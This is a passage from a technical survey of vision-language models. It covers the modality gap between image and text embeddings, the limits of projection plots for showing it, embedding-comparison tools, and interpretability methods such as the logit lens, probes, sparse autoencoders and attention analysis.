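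A modality gap can take up one of a plot's two axes. Suppose we add a third photograph and caption to the small example, with their content in a new fourth coordinate. The three photographs are then all 1.13 apart. PCA's first axis is now the gap, which leaves only one axis for the content. Three points on a line cannot all be equally far apart, so at least one pair of photographs appears no more than half as far apart as it really is. Something similar happens in CLIP, where Bahrudeen and Abdul Rahim could tell images from texts with 98% accuracy using only the first two PCA directions.

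The second method, t-SNE, tries to keep neighbours together. It converts distances into probabilities that two points are neighbours, pᵢⱼ in the original space and qᵢⱼ on the plane, and moves the points to minimize

KL = Σ pᵢⱼ ln(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ).

If the plot separates two close neighbours, so that p = 0.1 and q = 0.01, the pair adds 0.23 to this sum. A pair with the values reversed, which is distant in the original space but close on the plot, contributes −0.02. The method therefore does much more to keep neighbours close than to keep distant points apart, and the distances between clusters on the plot mean little. The result also depends on random starting positions and the user's settings.

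UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours and arranges the resulting network on the plane. It preserves local neighbourhoods better than the overall layout. When unrelated photographs are more similar to each other than to their captions, the network has few links between images and texts, and UMAP draws them as two separate clusters. The distance between these clusters in the plot does not measure the gap between images and texts in the original space.

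A plot can also hide a gap between images and texts. Bahrudeen and Abdul Rahim compared versions of CLIP and CLOOB with the same type of vision transformer and the same 400 million training pairs. On MSCOCO, UMAP showed CLOOB's images and texts intermingled, but a linear classifier could still tell them apart with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 100% for CLIP. On new data from the same source as the training pairs, the classifier's accuracy was 75.2% for CLOOB and 99.9% for CLIP. CLOOB had closed much of its gap only on data like its training pairs, and the MSCOCO plot did not show the gap that remained.

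Humer and colleagues describe two ways to remove the gap from the plot without changing the model. One arranges the images with UMAP, then places each caption near the images it is most similar to. The other joins the embeddings of an image and its caption into one long vector and plots a single point per pair. *ModalChorus* (2024) uses a projection designed to show relations between images and texts despite the gap. These plots are useful for browsing a collection, but they cannot show whether a model has a gap.

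### Fitting the map to image-text alignment

Someone checking an image generator or filtering training data may want a map that shows how well each image fits its text. A common measure of this fit is CLIPScore, which is based on the similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the image and the text. Ordinary projections ignore such scores, so good and bad matches can overlap. A contour map that averages neighbouring scores would then be inaccurate, for example showing 20 for two pairs that score 30 and 10.

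Ye, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *DKMap*, address this by fitting the projection and the contour map together. They add the accuracy of the contour map to what t-SNE optimizes. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AKRMap*, describe a closely related method in detail. A small neural network gives each image-text pair k a position Pₖ on the plane. The map's value at any point x is a weighted average of the scores sₖ around it:

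ŝ(x) = Σₖ K(x − Pₖ) sₖ / Σₖ K(x − Pₖ),  with K(d) = 1 / (1 + α‖d‖²ᵝ).

The weight K falls with distance at a rate set by α and β, which are adjusted during training. The network minimizes the sum of the KL term from t-SNE and 0.125 times the squared error of the map. A pair with a score of 10 among pairs with scores of 30 therefore tends to move away from them, unless the move would separate too many neighbours.

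AKRMap's error for a score that predicts human preference was about 43% lower than t-SNE's on images that the network had not seen in training, but it preserves neighbourhoods less well. A position on the map reflects both content and score, so pairs in the same low-scoring area may have little in common besides their low scores.

DKMap also lets users zoom in. It adjusts α to show more local detail and uses held-out points to avoid overfitting. Its demonstrations include a collection of about a million generated images and a training dataset of about a billion pairs.

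A map of this kind can compare two models if both have processed the same inputs. AKRMap gave about 590,000 captions to two image generators, Infinity-2B and Stable Diffusion 2.1, and coloured one map by the difference in their scores. A region with a large difference contained mostly captions about athletes. For these captions, Stable Diffusion had often failed to draw people properly or had produced black-and-white pictures.

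### Comparing neighbours instead of positions

Each dual encoder has its own embedding space, so the coordinates of two models are not directly comparable. Rotating CLIP's whole space would give every embedding new coordinates without changing any cosine similarity or the model's behavior. The directions in two separately trained spaces need not correspond, and the spaces may not even have the same number of dimensions. Each projection also discards different information. If a photograph of a dog is at the top left of one model's plot and the bottom right of another's, the difference in position is not evidence of how the models differ.

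Procrustes alignment makes two spaces easier to compare by rotating one to fit the other as closely as possible. It works only if the two spaces have nearly the same shape. For *Embedding Comparator*, Boggust, Carter and Satyanarayan (2022) interviewed 13 people who worked with embeddings. Several distrusted both Procrustes alignment and t-SNE. One had stopped using t-SNE and said, "You can tease apart whatever you want from t-SNE." Eleven compared the nearest neighbours of particular items instead, but several worried that they were choosing the items arbitrarily.

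The Embedding Comparator carries out this comparison for every item. It finds the k nearest neighbours of an item in each space, with k = 50 by default, and computes the Jaccard similarity of the two sets:

J = number of neighbours in both sets / number of neighbours in either set.

If 25 of the 50 neighbours are the same, J is 25/75, or 0.33. The score can be computed without aligning the spaces, even if they have different numbers of dimensions. Rotation and the choice of projection don't affect it.

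The tool shows a scatter plot of each space and a histogram of the scores. Two columns of small panels called dominoes sit beside the plots, one for the items that differ most between the spaces and one for those that differ least. Each domino shows an item's neighbours in both spaces, using colours and lists to distinguish shared neighbours from those found in only one space. A user can select a region of a plot to see its dominoes, or point at a domino to find the item's neighbours in the plots.

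In one case study, Boggust and colleagues compared emojis by their pixels and by their written descriptions. Most emojis had a similarity score below 10%, and none exceeded 40%. The baseball's neighbours were other white, round objects in the pixel space and other sports in the text space. Only the football appeared in both sets of neighbours.

Fifteen users also tried the Embedding Comparator on word embeddings from books of 1800–1810 and of 1990–2000. Each spent half the session with the tool and half in a programming notebook with ready-made code for projections and nearest neighbours.

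| Average per user | Embedding Comparator | Notebook |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first insight | 1 min 16 s | 8 min 13 s |
| Insights | 10.7 | 4.1 |
| Theories | 1.7 | 0.3 |

An insight was any meaningful similarity or difference the user pointed out, such as "aids" changing meaning from "help" to the disease. A theory was either an explanation for an insight or a wish to look for one in the data or model. The study shows that sorting items by how much they differ speeds up exploration. It did not measure how many insights were correct. Words from different periods may also be easier to interpret than two versions of CLIP.

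For dual encoders, users of this method must also decide what counts as a neighbour. If images and captions are in the same pool, a large modality gap fills an image's list of neighbours with other images. Comparing images only with images avoids this, but it leaves out the matching between images and captions that the model was built for.

Newer tools are better at drawing large collections than at comparing them. *Embedding Atlas* (Ren, Hohman and colleagues, 2025) can display four million points smoothly in a web browser but has no side-by-side view of two embedding spaces.

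### What causes the modality gap?

Liang and colleagues traced the gap to the state of the encoders before training. A randomly initialized network maps all its inputs into a narrow cone. In one image network, pairs of embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.99. Different random weights produce different cones, even for the same inputs, so the embeddings of two encoders start out apart, and contrastive training preserves the separation.

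In *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) show mathematically how this can happen. If both modalities start as tight, distant clusters, training first removes the variation within each cluster along the direction of the gap. All images then share one coordinate in this direction and all texts share another, as in the small example. Under certain conditions, the forces that pull matching pairs together and push others apart then cancel out in this direction, so training aligns images and texts in all other directions but leaves the gap as it is.

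But a gap can appear even when two encoders start with identical weights. In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) trained two such encoders on altered copies of the same handwritten digits. The gap was 0.75 at a temperature of 0.01 but only 0.07 at a temperature of 0.09. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) had already argued that contrastive training itself creates the gap and proposed calling it the contrastive gap.

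Mager and colleagues explain the role of temperature by how much mistakes add to the loss. Suppose the right caption has a similarity of 0.45 and a wrong one 0.50. At a temperature of 0.01, this mistake adds about 5.0 to the loss. If the model narrows the difference to 0.01, the mistake adds only 1.3, although the wrong caption still ranks first. A model that cannot avoid mistakes can therefore lower its loss by packing the captions into a tight cluster away from the images, which makes all similarities more alike.

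Captions that omit much of what is in the image make mistakes harder to avoid. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, varied how many attributes the captions of synthetic images mentioned, and concluded that the main cause of the gap was that captions contain less information than images. Their result fits Mager and colleagues' explanation, but this imbalance cannot fully explain the gap, because the digit experiment produced one with two inputs of the same kind.

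### Is a smaller gap better?

Mager and colleagues compared three ways of training CLIP further on MSCOCO: the standard loss, the same loss with a much higher temperature, and their own method, which keeps the temperature low but includes some comparisons between two images or two captions.

| Training | Gap | Right caption ranked first | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loss, low temperature | 0.88 | 75.8% | 51.9% |
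| Standard loss, high temperature | 0.02 | 49.7% | 15.5% |
| A few same-modality comparisons | 0.12 | 75.8% | 54.0% |

ImageNet tests how well a model recognizes 1,000 kinds of object, and these models were not trained on it. The high temperature nearly eliminated the gap but ruined the model, while the third method reduced the gap and slightly improved accuracy. Another method shrank the gap about as much but lowered ImageNet accuracy to 43.6%, so the size of the gap does not determine how well a model works.

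Comparisons between existing models are harder to interpret. Schrodi and colleagues found that models with larger gaps performed slightly better across 98 dual encoders. But model size and other factors had a stronger effect, and the relationship reversed once they controlled for them. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026), the gap mostly shrank as the encoders grew, but performance did not follow the same pattern.

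The length of Δ is also an imperfect measure for comparing models, because it doesn't account for how widely each model spreads its embeddings. Schrodi and colleagues instead use m / (w + m), where m is the average distance between an image and its own caption and w reflects the distances within each modality. With distances scaled from 0 to 1, the small example has m = 0.36 and w = 0.32, so the ratio is 0.53.

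The effect of closing the gap in a finished model depends on the method and on what the model is used for. Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, found that a single direction accounts for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between the mean image and the mean text in versions of CLIP and a similar model, SigLIP. They tested several ways of removing the gap on three tasks. The table shows the average change in each task's score, in points out of 100.

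| Change to the embeddings | Classifying images | Finding captions for images and vice versa | Searching images and texts together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the average offset in the gap direction | −2.1 | −6.9 | +13.2 |
| Delete the gap direction and rescale to length 1 | −9.1 | −14.3 | +12.2 |
| Subtract each modality's whole mean and rescale | +2.5 | −1.4 | +16.9 |

In the small example, a mixed search for the item most similar to photograph 1 returns photograph 2, with a similarity of 0.36, ahead of the right caption at 0.28. Removing the first coordinate and rescaling raises the caption's score to 1 and lowers the other photograph's to 0, so the search returns the right caption instead.

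Classification suffers when the class names have different coordinates in the gap direction. Suppose the average image has a coordinate of 0.6, "dog" has −0.6 and "frog" has −0.5. Subtracting 0.6 from an image's coordinate raises the score of "dog" by 0.36 and that of "frog" by 0.30, which can reverse a close decision. Such a subtraction changed 27% of the predictions in Sharma and Saxena's tests. Accuracy fell by only 2 percentage points, because 7.8% of all predictions went from right to wrong and 5.8% went from wrong to right. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) studies a related problem, in which predictions concentrate on a few classes after a correction.

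Chowers and colleagues avoided such changes by moving the texts only in directions in which they do not differ from one another. Closing the gap this way left accuracy the same but made predictions more stable. Suppose rounding the numbers in an embedding shifts a wrong caption 0.1 closer to the images in the gap direction. With a gap of 1.2, its squared distance from every image falls by 0.23, which may be enough to put it ahead of the right caption. With no gap, the same shift changes the squared distance by only 0.01. In their experiments, closing the gap made several versions of CLIP less sensitive to rounding and improved accuracy when they reworded the answers to questions about images.

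## What do a model's inner layers hold, and how can it be shown?

A hidden state in LLaVA-1.5 is a list of 4,096 numbers. For a patch on the man's sleeve, it may encode that the patch is yellow or that it belongs to a shirt, but none of the numbers has a label. Researchers have three main ways to find out what a hidden state encodes. The logit lens turns it into words, a probe tests it for one property the researcher chose in advance, and a sparse autoencoder splits it into features whose meaning people work out from examples.

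### Words over the image

The final output step, which the logit lens applies early, multiplies a hidden state by a matrix U to get a score for every word in the vocabulary. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting probabilities for a visual token with hidden state h:

p = softmax(Uh).

Suppose h is (2, 1), and the rows of U are (1.5, 0) for "yellow", (1, 2) for "shirt" and (0.5, 0.5) for "the". The scores are 3, 4 and 1.5, so the probabilities are 0.25, 0.69 and 0.06. A tool can then write the most probable word, "shirt", over that patch of the photograph and label every other patch at each layer in the same way. The words depend only on the image, because the question comes after the visual tokens.

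*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* found that image tokens in LLaVA-1.5 often decoded to words more specific than the object's name. Tokens from a sweater decoded to "diam" and "cross", which fit its diamond pattern. Across 170 photographs with large objects, 23.7% of an object's tokens decoded to its name in the best layer for each photograph, which was layer 25.7 of 33 on average. Choosing the best layer after seeing the results raises this figure, but counting words like "diam" as misses lowers it. The rate was 6.5% in Qwen2-VL-2B, a smaller model.

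Words also appear at different depths for different objects. In an example from *Encoded but Unused* (2026), the tokens of a plate decoded to nothing useful in the early layers and to "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers on, while the tokens of a hat and a bowl decoded to the right nouns almost from the start.

Some decoded words have little to do with the patch. In a picture of apples, background tokens decoded to numbers, possibly the number of apples. Overwriting those tokens did not change the model's description, and the numbers still appeared, so the numbers may be a by-product of the language model. In *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026), visual tokens in layers 26 to 28 of a VLM decoded to commas, "a" and "in". Once a component that the visual tokens shared with text in general was removed, the same patches decoded to words such as "bench" and "refrigerator".

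Such failures occur because the matrix U fits the last layer, which predicts the next word, while earlier layers may encode the same content in a different form. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) therefore compared visual tokens with words in context. They ran about three million image captions through the language model and stored each word's hidden states at eight depths. For each visual token, they looked up the stored hidden states with the highest cosine similarity. A patch of a church tower matched the word "clocks" in a caption about a large tower with clocks.

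GPT-5 judged whether any of the top five words for a visual token described the patch, a related idea or something elsewhere in the image. Averaged over 15 VLMs and all layers, 68% of visual tokens passed this test with LatentLens and 24% with the logit lens. The logit lens did worst in early layers, although the tokens' hidden states changed little from layer to layer. If the logit lens finds nothing in an early layer, as with the plate, the layer may therefore still hold information that the method misses.

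For example, on an image patch showing the written word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch", while the logit lens returned "potato", a plausible next word. But the 68% figure is generous. Agreement between GPT-5 and human annotators was only moderate (a kappa of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement), and captions consist largely of words for visible things, which are more likely to match something in a photograph. Krojer and colleagues also did not test whether the decoded content affects the model's answers.

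### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as an object's colour, from hidden states. The researcher collects hidden states for many images with known colours, trains the classifier on some of them and tests it on the rest. The model stays unchanged. A plot of the probe's accuracy against layer depth shows where colour becomes easy to extract. For example, the probe might predict colours well from layer 20 but not from layer 5.

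A probe can be highly accurate for a trivial reason. In *Reading Between the Layers*, Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva (2026) rendered words as pictures and trained probes to predict the words' length. Longer words take up more space, so a probe could succeed without any information about letters. To correct for this, they ran the same test on blank rectangles as wide as the words and subtracted the accuracy a probe could reach using width alone.

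They also trained classifiers on photographs of 143 kinds of object and tested them on pictures of the objects' written names, and vice versa. In CLIP's image encoder, accuracy began to rise about 40% of the way through the layers when classifiers were trained and tested on photographs, and about 60% of the way through when they were trained and tested on written words. Transfer between the two appeared only in the last tenth of the layers. Two encoders of similar size that had learned from images without captions, DINO and MAE, recognized both photographs and words well, but classifiers trained on one showed almost no transfer to the other.

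### VLM-Lens

Every VLM has its own code, so extracting hidden states from several of them used to take a lot of engineering. *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence* (Sheta, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presented VLM-Lens, a toolkit that extracts these states from 16 open base models and more than 30 variants, including CLIP, LLaVA, InternVL and Qwen2-VL. The user lists a model, some layers, a folder of images and a prompt in a short configuration file. As the model runs, functions called hooks copy the output of the chosen layers into a database that has the same columns for every model.

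Two models can be compared by the accuracy of probes trained on their hidden states, even though the hidden states themselves cannot be compared number by number. In their first experiment, Sheta and colleagues used computer-generated scenes of cubes, cylinders and similar objects, with questions such as "The big brown shiny thing is in what shape?" The six sets of questions covered colour, material, number, shape, size and yes-or-no facts. For the middle and last layers of eight models, they averaged the hidden states of all input tokens and trained a probe to predict the answer from the average. They trained a second probe on shuffled labels to show how accurate a probe can be when the labels have no real relation to the hidden states.

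Probes on Qwen2-VL-7B and MiniCPM-o were almost perfect on many of the question sets, while those on LLaVA-1.5-7B did only slightly better than the control. Colour was the easiest property to extract across the models. Sheta and colleagues interpret LLaVA's result as a sign of weaker competence, but averaging over some 600 tokens can obscure information that only a few tokens hold, and in LLaVA most of the information about an object is in and around its own patches. The wording of a question may also give away part of the answer. Shuffling the labels cannot detect this, but rerunning the probes with the images blanked out would.

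The second experiment adapted the Stroop test, in which people struggle to name the ink colour of a word like "red" printed in blue. Sheta and colleagues showed LLaVA-1.5-7B images of a colour word written in a different colour, on a background of a third colour, and asked for the colour in one word. They used PCA to reduce the dimensions of the hidden states for these images and for ten web images of each colour, then compared the two sets.

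For all three colours, hidden states were more similar to those for the matching colour than to those for other colours. The background had the strongest effect, which is unsurprising because it fills most of the image. More surprisingly, the colour that the word named had a stronger effect than the colour of its letters. The colours separated clearly only with enough PCA directions, so colour does not lie along a single line in the hidden states.

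VLM-Lens stores outputs but not gradients, so it does not support methods such as Grad-CAM.

### Labelling CLIP's attention heads

Each attention head in CLIP's image encoder adds a vector to the image embedding, so researchers can study what information a single head contributes. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (Madasu, Lal and colleagues, 2024) uses an algorithm called TextSpan to describe the heads of the last four layers in words for *CLIP-InterpreT*, an interactive tool. TextSpan starts with a head's outputs for many images and a long list of text descriptions.

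1. Find the description along whose direction the head's outputs vary most.
2. Remove that direction from the remaining data, so that the next description has to account for something else.
3. Repeat until there are enough descriptions.

ChatGPT then gave each head a label, such as "colors" or "animals", after seeing five hand-labelled examples. CLIP-InterpreT users can upload an image and find its nearest neighbours according to a single head. For a picture of pandas, a "colors" head returned pictures with similar colours, and an "animals" head returned other animals. Other views combine all heads with the same label, find images for a text, draw a heatmap for a text, or contrast the heatmaps of two texts.

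Madasu and colleagues scored six CLIP models on entanglement and association. Entanglement is how often heads share a label, so a low score means more distinct heads. Association is the proportion of heads for which the researchers judged that at least three descriptions fit the label.

| Model size | Patch size (pixels) | Training data | Entanglement | Association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32 | OpenAI | 0.437 | 0.437 |
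| Base | 32 | DataComp | 0.520 | 0.145 |
| Base | 16 | OpenAI | 0.500 | 0.354 |
| Base | 16 | LAION-2B | 0.541 | 0.166 |
| Large | 14 | OpenAI | 0.359 | 0.453 |
| Large | 14 | LAION-2B | 0.343 | 0.562 |

They concluded that larger CLIP models are generally easier to interpret. The large models have the best scores in both columns, but they also have the smallest patches, so the table doesn't show whether model size or patch size explains the scores. Among OpenAI's models, the best association score for a base model corresponds to 21 of 48 heads and the large model's score to 29 of 64, nearly the same proportion. For the base models, the training data made a much bigger difference.

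The example heatmaps are less informative than the scores. A head labeled "environment/weather" highlighted flowers, a tornado and the sun when the text mentioned them. All three stand out in their pictures, so a head with a different label might have highlighted them too.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what the researcher thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder has no such list. It is a small network that learns to rebuild hidden states from a large set of features, with only a few active at a time. In the version that most of the work on VLMs uses, the feature activations z and the reconstruction x̂ of a hidden state x are

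z = TopK(ReLU(E(x − b))),  x̂ = Dz + b.

The matrix E computes an activation for every feature, ReLU replaces negative activations with zero, and TopK keeps the K largest. Each column of D is the direction that one feature contributes to the reconstruction. Training adjusts E, D and the offset b to minimize the average of

‖x − x̂‖², with at most K features active.

Other versions have no fixed K and minimize ‖x − x̂‖² + λΣzₖ instead, so that every active feature costs something.

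Suppose x is (3, 1), b is zero, and there are four features that point right, up, left and down. Their activations are 3, 1, 0 and 0. With K = 2 the reconstruction is exact, while with K = 1 it is (3, 0), with an error of 1. Real autoencoders have far more features than the hidden state has numbers. *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses one for Qwen3-VL-8B that turns 4,096 numbers into 32,768 features, with 32 active for each token. Researchers hope each feature stands for one recognizable thing, which a single number in a hidden state rarely does.

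To show a feature, a tool displays the images and texts that activate it most, usually with the inactive patches blacked out. Because there are so many features, researchers use another model to label them. In *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026) checked such labels on the first 5,000 of 131,072 features in LLaVA-NeXT-8B. They used CLIP to compare each feature's top images with all the labels. With an earlier labelling method, the feature's own label was the best match in only 15% of cases and among the top five in 31%.

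Lanza and colleagues gave the labelling model each image's question and answer as well as the visible patches, and the rates rose to 45% and 79%. Their method also produced fewer labels for images, about 600 instead of 1,391, so each label had fewer alternatives. A label may now describe the question's topic rather than the patches that activated the feature.

They counted a feature as multimodal if its image label and its text label were similar enough. Of the 249 features with both labels, 132 passed at their threshold of 0.8, but 223 would have passed at 0.7 and only 23 at 0.9.

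### Do images and texts share features?

Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*, measured how far each feature of CLIP favours one modality. Their Modality Dominance Score compares a feature's activation for an image, zᵢ, with its activation for the matching caption, zₜ, and averages over many pairs:

R = average of zᵢ / (zᵢ + zₜ).

A feature with an activation of 3 for photographs and 1 for their captions scores 0.75. Yan and colleagues called a feature image-dominant if it scored more than one standard deviation above the mean, text-dominant if it scored more than one below, and cross-modal otherwise.

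One image-dominant feature responded to repetitive patterns and another to ocean blue. Text-dominant features included one for happy couples and one for "strong emotion", and one cross-modal feature responded to outdoor scenery. Most features were cross-modal, but the cut-offs nearly guarantee this, because about 68% of values in a bell-shaped distribution lie within one standard deviation of the mean, whatever the model has learned.

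The label "strong emotion" is also open to doubt. The feature's top texts include one that calls a sinkhole terrifying and a cheerful one about showing off one's nails in front of a castle, so the feature may respond to a chatty style or to exclamation marks. Top examples show only a feature's strongest activations and leave out the many weaker ones, where a neat label is more likely to fail.

Yan and colleagues found some support for the groups by removing features from the representations of photographs of people and measuring the probability of the original gender label. The probability fell from 0.834 to 0.785 without the image-dominant features, to 0.828 without the text-dominant ones, and to 0.815 without randomly chosen ones. For captions, only removing the text-dominant features made a sizeable difference.

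Later work with ordinary sparse autoencoders found that many features activate only for images or only for texts, even in models trained to match the two. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings* that the autoencoder partly causes this. For example, suppose CLIP represents a photograph of a dog as (0.6, 0.8) and the word "dog" as (−0.6, 0.8), where the first number reflects the modality gap. An autoencoder can rebuild the photograph's vector with two features, "image" and "dog", or with a single feature for photographs of dogs. Sparsity favours the single feature, which hides the "dog" component that the photograph and the word share.

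Dhimoïla and colleagues added a small reward to an autoencoder's training for activating the same features for an image and its caption. They tested this on six dual encoders. In CLIP, the ordinary autoencoder's shared features accounted for a third as much of the match between images and captions as its single-modality features did; with the reward, they accounted for four times as much. The reconstruction still captured 84% of the variation, down from 86%. Two autoencoders that reconstruct about equally well can therefore support opposite conclusions about whether CLIP matches images to captions mainly through shared features.

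On artificial data whose shared features were known, the reward raised the accuracy of recovering them from 0.29 to 0.52. When images and texts used different directions for the same concept, results were equally good with and without the reward, so it did not create false shared features. Removing the single-modality features nearly closed the modality gap. Most models afterward matched images and captions about as well as they had before, though CLIP's smaller version lost some accuracy.

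*Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) argues instead that images and texts often encode a concept along different directions, so a single autoencoder for both reconstructs them less well. Its method trains one autoencoder per modality and then matches their features. The disagreement is about how often the directions differ, which may vary between concepts.

### Mixed neighbourhoods in two models

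Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026), in *Through the LENS*, looked for shared content in decoder-based VLMs without assuming that a concept is a single direction. LENS divides the hidden states of a layer into 8,192 neighbourhoods. Each has a centre μₖ and ten directions Wₖ along which its members vary, so that a hidden state in neighbourhood k is

x = μₖ + Wₖz + noise.

The team sampled equal numbers of visual and text tokens from captioned images and assigned each token to its most probable neighbourhood. A neighbourhood counts as mixed if neither kind makes up 80% of its tokens.

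| Model | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (layers 8, 16, 29) | 0 mixed | 55 | 472 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (layers 9, 18, 27) | 464 mixed | 61 | 128 |

Kachko and colleagues link the early mixing in Qwen3-VL to the extra image features that enter its first three layers. This is plausible, but the two models differ in many other ways. In both models, over 94% of neighbourhoods belonged mainly to one modality at every depth. Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens resemble words even at the input. The two findings are compatible because early visual tokens most resembled words from the middle layers, whereas LENS compares tokens within the same layer.

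A VLM wrote the labels for LENS too, and one published example shows how they can go wrong. A mixed neighbourhood in LLaVA is labelled as being about space exploration and launches. Its top image patches fit that label, but two of its text snippets are about a tennis player and a pop artist launching something, so the neighbourhood may respond to the word "launch" in any sense.

To test whether neighbourhoods affect the output, Kachko and colleagues moved hidden states part of the way towards a centre μₖ and checked whether the model's text turned to the labelled concept and stayed fluent. On a scale from 0 to 2, moving the visual tokens in layer 8 of LLaVA scored 1.31 for image-dominated centres and 1.24 for text-dominated ones, compared with 0.23 for directions from a sparse autoencoder. These are medians of each concept's best result across many intervention strengths, and the autoencoder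 had its own set of concepts, so the comparison is only approximate. People who rated 80 outputs also preferred LENS to the autoencoder by a wide margin.

### When the answer is inside but does not come out

A probe can find information that the model does not use. Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, tested this by measuring inner layers and answers separately. Each question used two images. The first had a marked location and the second had four candidates, A to D, and the model had to choose the one that matched. Zhang took three measurements:

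- the model's answer
- a probe on the hidden state from which the model produces its answer
- a readout that compares the hidden states at the marked location and the four candidates, which the model would have to find for itself.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, where guessing would give 25%.

| | Copies of a squiggle | Same point, two views | Same part, two objects |
|---|---|---|---|
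| Answer correct | 41% | 77% | 44% |
| Probe correct | 64% | 80% | 43% |
| Readout's lead over the probe | 36 points | 6 points | 16 points |

For squiggles, the readout was right every time. This is little evidence about the language model, because the copies were identical and the readout was already near-perfect at the output of the image encoder. The gap in accuracy between the probe and the model's answers is more informative. It was about as large for shapes with names as for squiggles, and it remained at 21 points after Zhang corrected for any preference for particular letters. When both images were replaced by grey, the probe got at most 31.5% right, so it depended on the images rather than the wording.

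When matching parts of two different objects, the model failed at an earlier stage. The visual tokens contained useful information, but little of it reached the position where the model answers, and a probe at that position did no better than the model itself.

Zhang then edited the directions that the probe relied on. Removing them, or multiplying their contribution by two or four, changed accuracy on the squiggles by at most 0.2 points, no more than editing random directions did. Pushing the same hidden state strongly towards a different letter changed about 3% of answers, so edits at this layer could affect the output. The hidden state did contain the information that the probe found, but the model's answer did not depend on it at that point.

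The model compared the two images using 32 attention heads in which tokens of the second image attend to the first. When Zhang spread these heads' attention evenly over the first image, accuracy on squiggles fell by 17 points, compared with at most 4 for other sets of heads. Accuracy on the task with two different objects fell by only 2 points, which suggests that the model hardly used these heads for that task. Training these heads on 2,000 examples raised accuracy on the two-object task from 43% to 71%. Training the same number of random heads in the same layers raised it to 68%, so most of the gain did not depend on which heads were trained.

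## How do architectures differ when the same picture is drawn of each?

An attention map can show which parts of the photograph of the man in the yellow shirt the word "yellow" attends to. UNITER, LXMERT and LLaVA-1.5 each have such a map, but CLIP does not, because its text encoder never receives the photograph. The weights in the three maps are not on the same scale, because the models differ in which tokens can attend to each other.

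The designs differ in which of the attention matrix's four blocks they have ("text to image" means that text tokens attend to image tokens).

| Design | Text to text | Text to image | Image to text | Image to image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual encoder (CLIP) | In the text encoder | None | None | In the image encoder |
| Single-stream fusion encoder (UNITER) | Every layer | Every layer | Every layer | Every layer |
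| Dual-stream fusion encoder (LXMERT) | Self-attention layers | Cross-attention layers | Cross-attention layers | Self-attention layers |
| Decoder-based VLM (LLaVA-1.5) | Earlier tokens only | Every layer | Empty for the question | Earlier tokens only |

The block in LLaVA-1.5 is empty because the image comes before the question, and tokens cannot attend to later ones. If the question came first, the visual tokens could attend to it, but the question tokens could no longer attend to the image. The answer comes last either way, so its tokens can attend to both the image and the question.

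Some decoder-based VLMs fill this block too. *Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026) measured all four blocks in PaliGemma-3B, which turns an image into 1,024 visual tokens. It reports average weights of 0.00065 from image to image, 0.00036 from image to text, 0.042 from text to image and 0.079 from text to text. The text-to-image figure is impossible, because a token's weights add up to 1 and 1,024 of them cannot average more than 0.001. The labels of the two cross-modal blocks are probably swapped. If they are, and there are eight text tokens, which fits the question "How many objects are in the image?", the weights add up to 1 for both kinds of token. A visual token then puts 34% of its attention on the text, and a text token puts 37% on the image.

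Shanbhag and colleagues conclude that text tokens attend mainly to text. The average text token receives 0.079 of the attention and the average visual token 0.00036, but most of that gap arises because there are 128 visual tokens for every text token. Summed over all tokens of each kind, 63% of the attention goes to text and 37% to the image.

### Two streams as a restricted single stream

*Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* shows that attention in a dual-stream model is a special case of attention in a single-stream model. A single-stream head computes a score for every pair of tokens, which gives two blocks of scores within a modality and two across modalities. Setting a block's scores to minus infinity before the softmax makes its attention weights zero, so all the attention goes to the remaining blocks. Removing the two cross-modal blocks this way gives a self-attention layer for each modality,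 and removing the two within-modality blocks gives a cross-attention layer. The match is exact if image and text share the query, key and value matrices, as they do in LXMERT's cross-attention layers.

This restriction changes what an attention weight means. Suppose that in a single-stream head the word "yellow" puts 0.60 and 0.20 of its attention on two other words, 0.15 on the shirt and 0.05 on the wall. Without the text block, the same scores give 0.75 on the shirt and 0.25 on the wall. If a tool scales each heatmap to its own maximum, the two maps look identical, although the image received 20% of the attention in one and 100% in the other. A dual-stream model's cross-attention weights cannot show that a word relied little on the image, because in those layers the word can attend only to the image.

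### UNITER's 144 heads and LXMERT

*Behind the Scene* (Cao, Gan and colleagues, 2020) compared single-stream and two-stream fusion encoders when fusion encoders were the leading design. UNITER, the single-stream model, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. LXMERT, the two-stream model, has nine layers for text and five for images, followed by five cross-modal layers.

Cao and colleagues first measured how much the models mix image and text. For each layer, they sorted the vectors into two clusters and scored how well the clusters matched the division into image and text, where 1 means complete separation. On a set of captioned photographs, UNITER's score fell from 0.36 in the first layer to 0.20 in the last. LXMERT's score rose from 0.42 to 0.75 over four cross-modal layers, then dropped to 0.43 in the fifth. With random weights, UNITER scored 0.99 and LXMERT 0.56 in every layer. UNITER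 therefore learned to mix the two, while LXMERT's design mixes them to some extent before any training. Cao and colleagues suggest that LXMERT keeps image and text apart because it processes them with separate sets of parameters.

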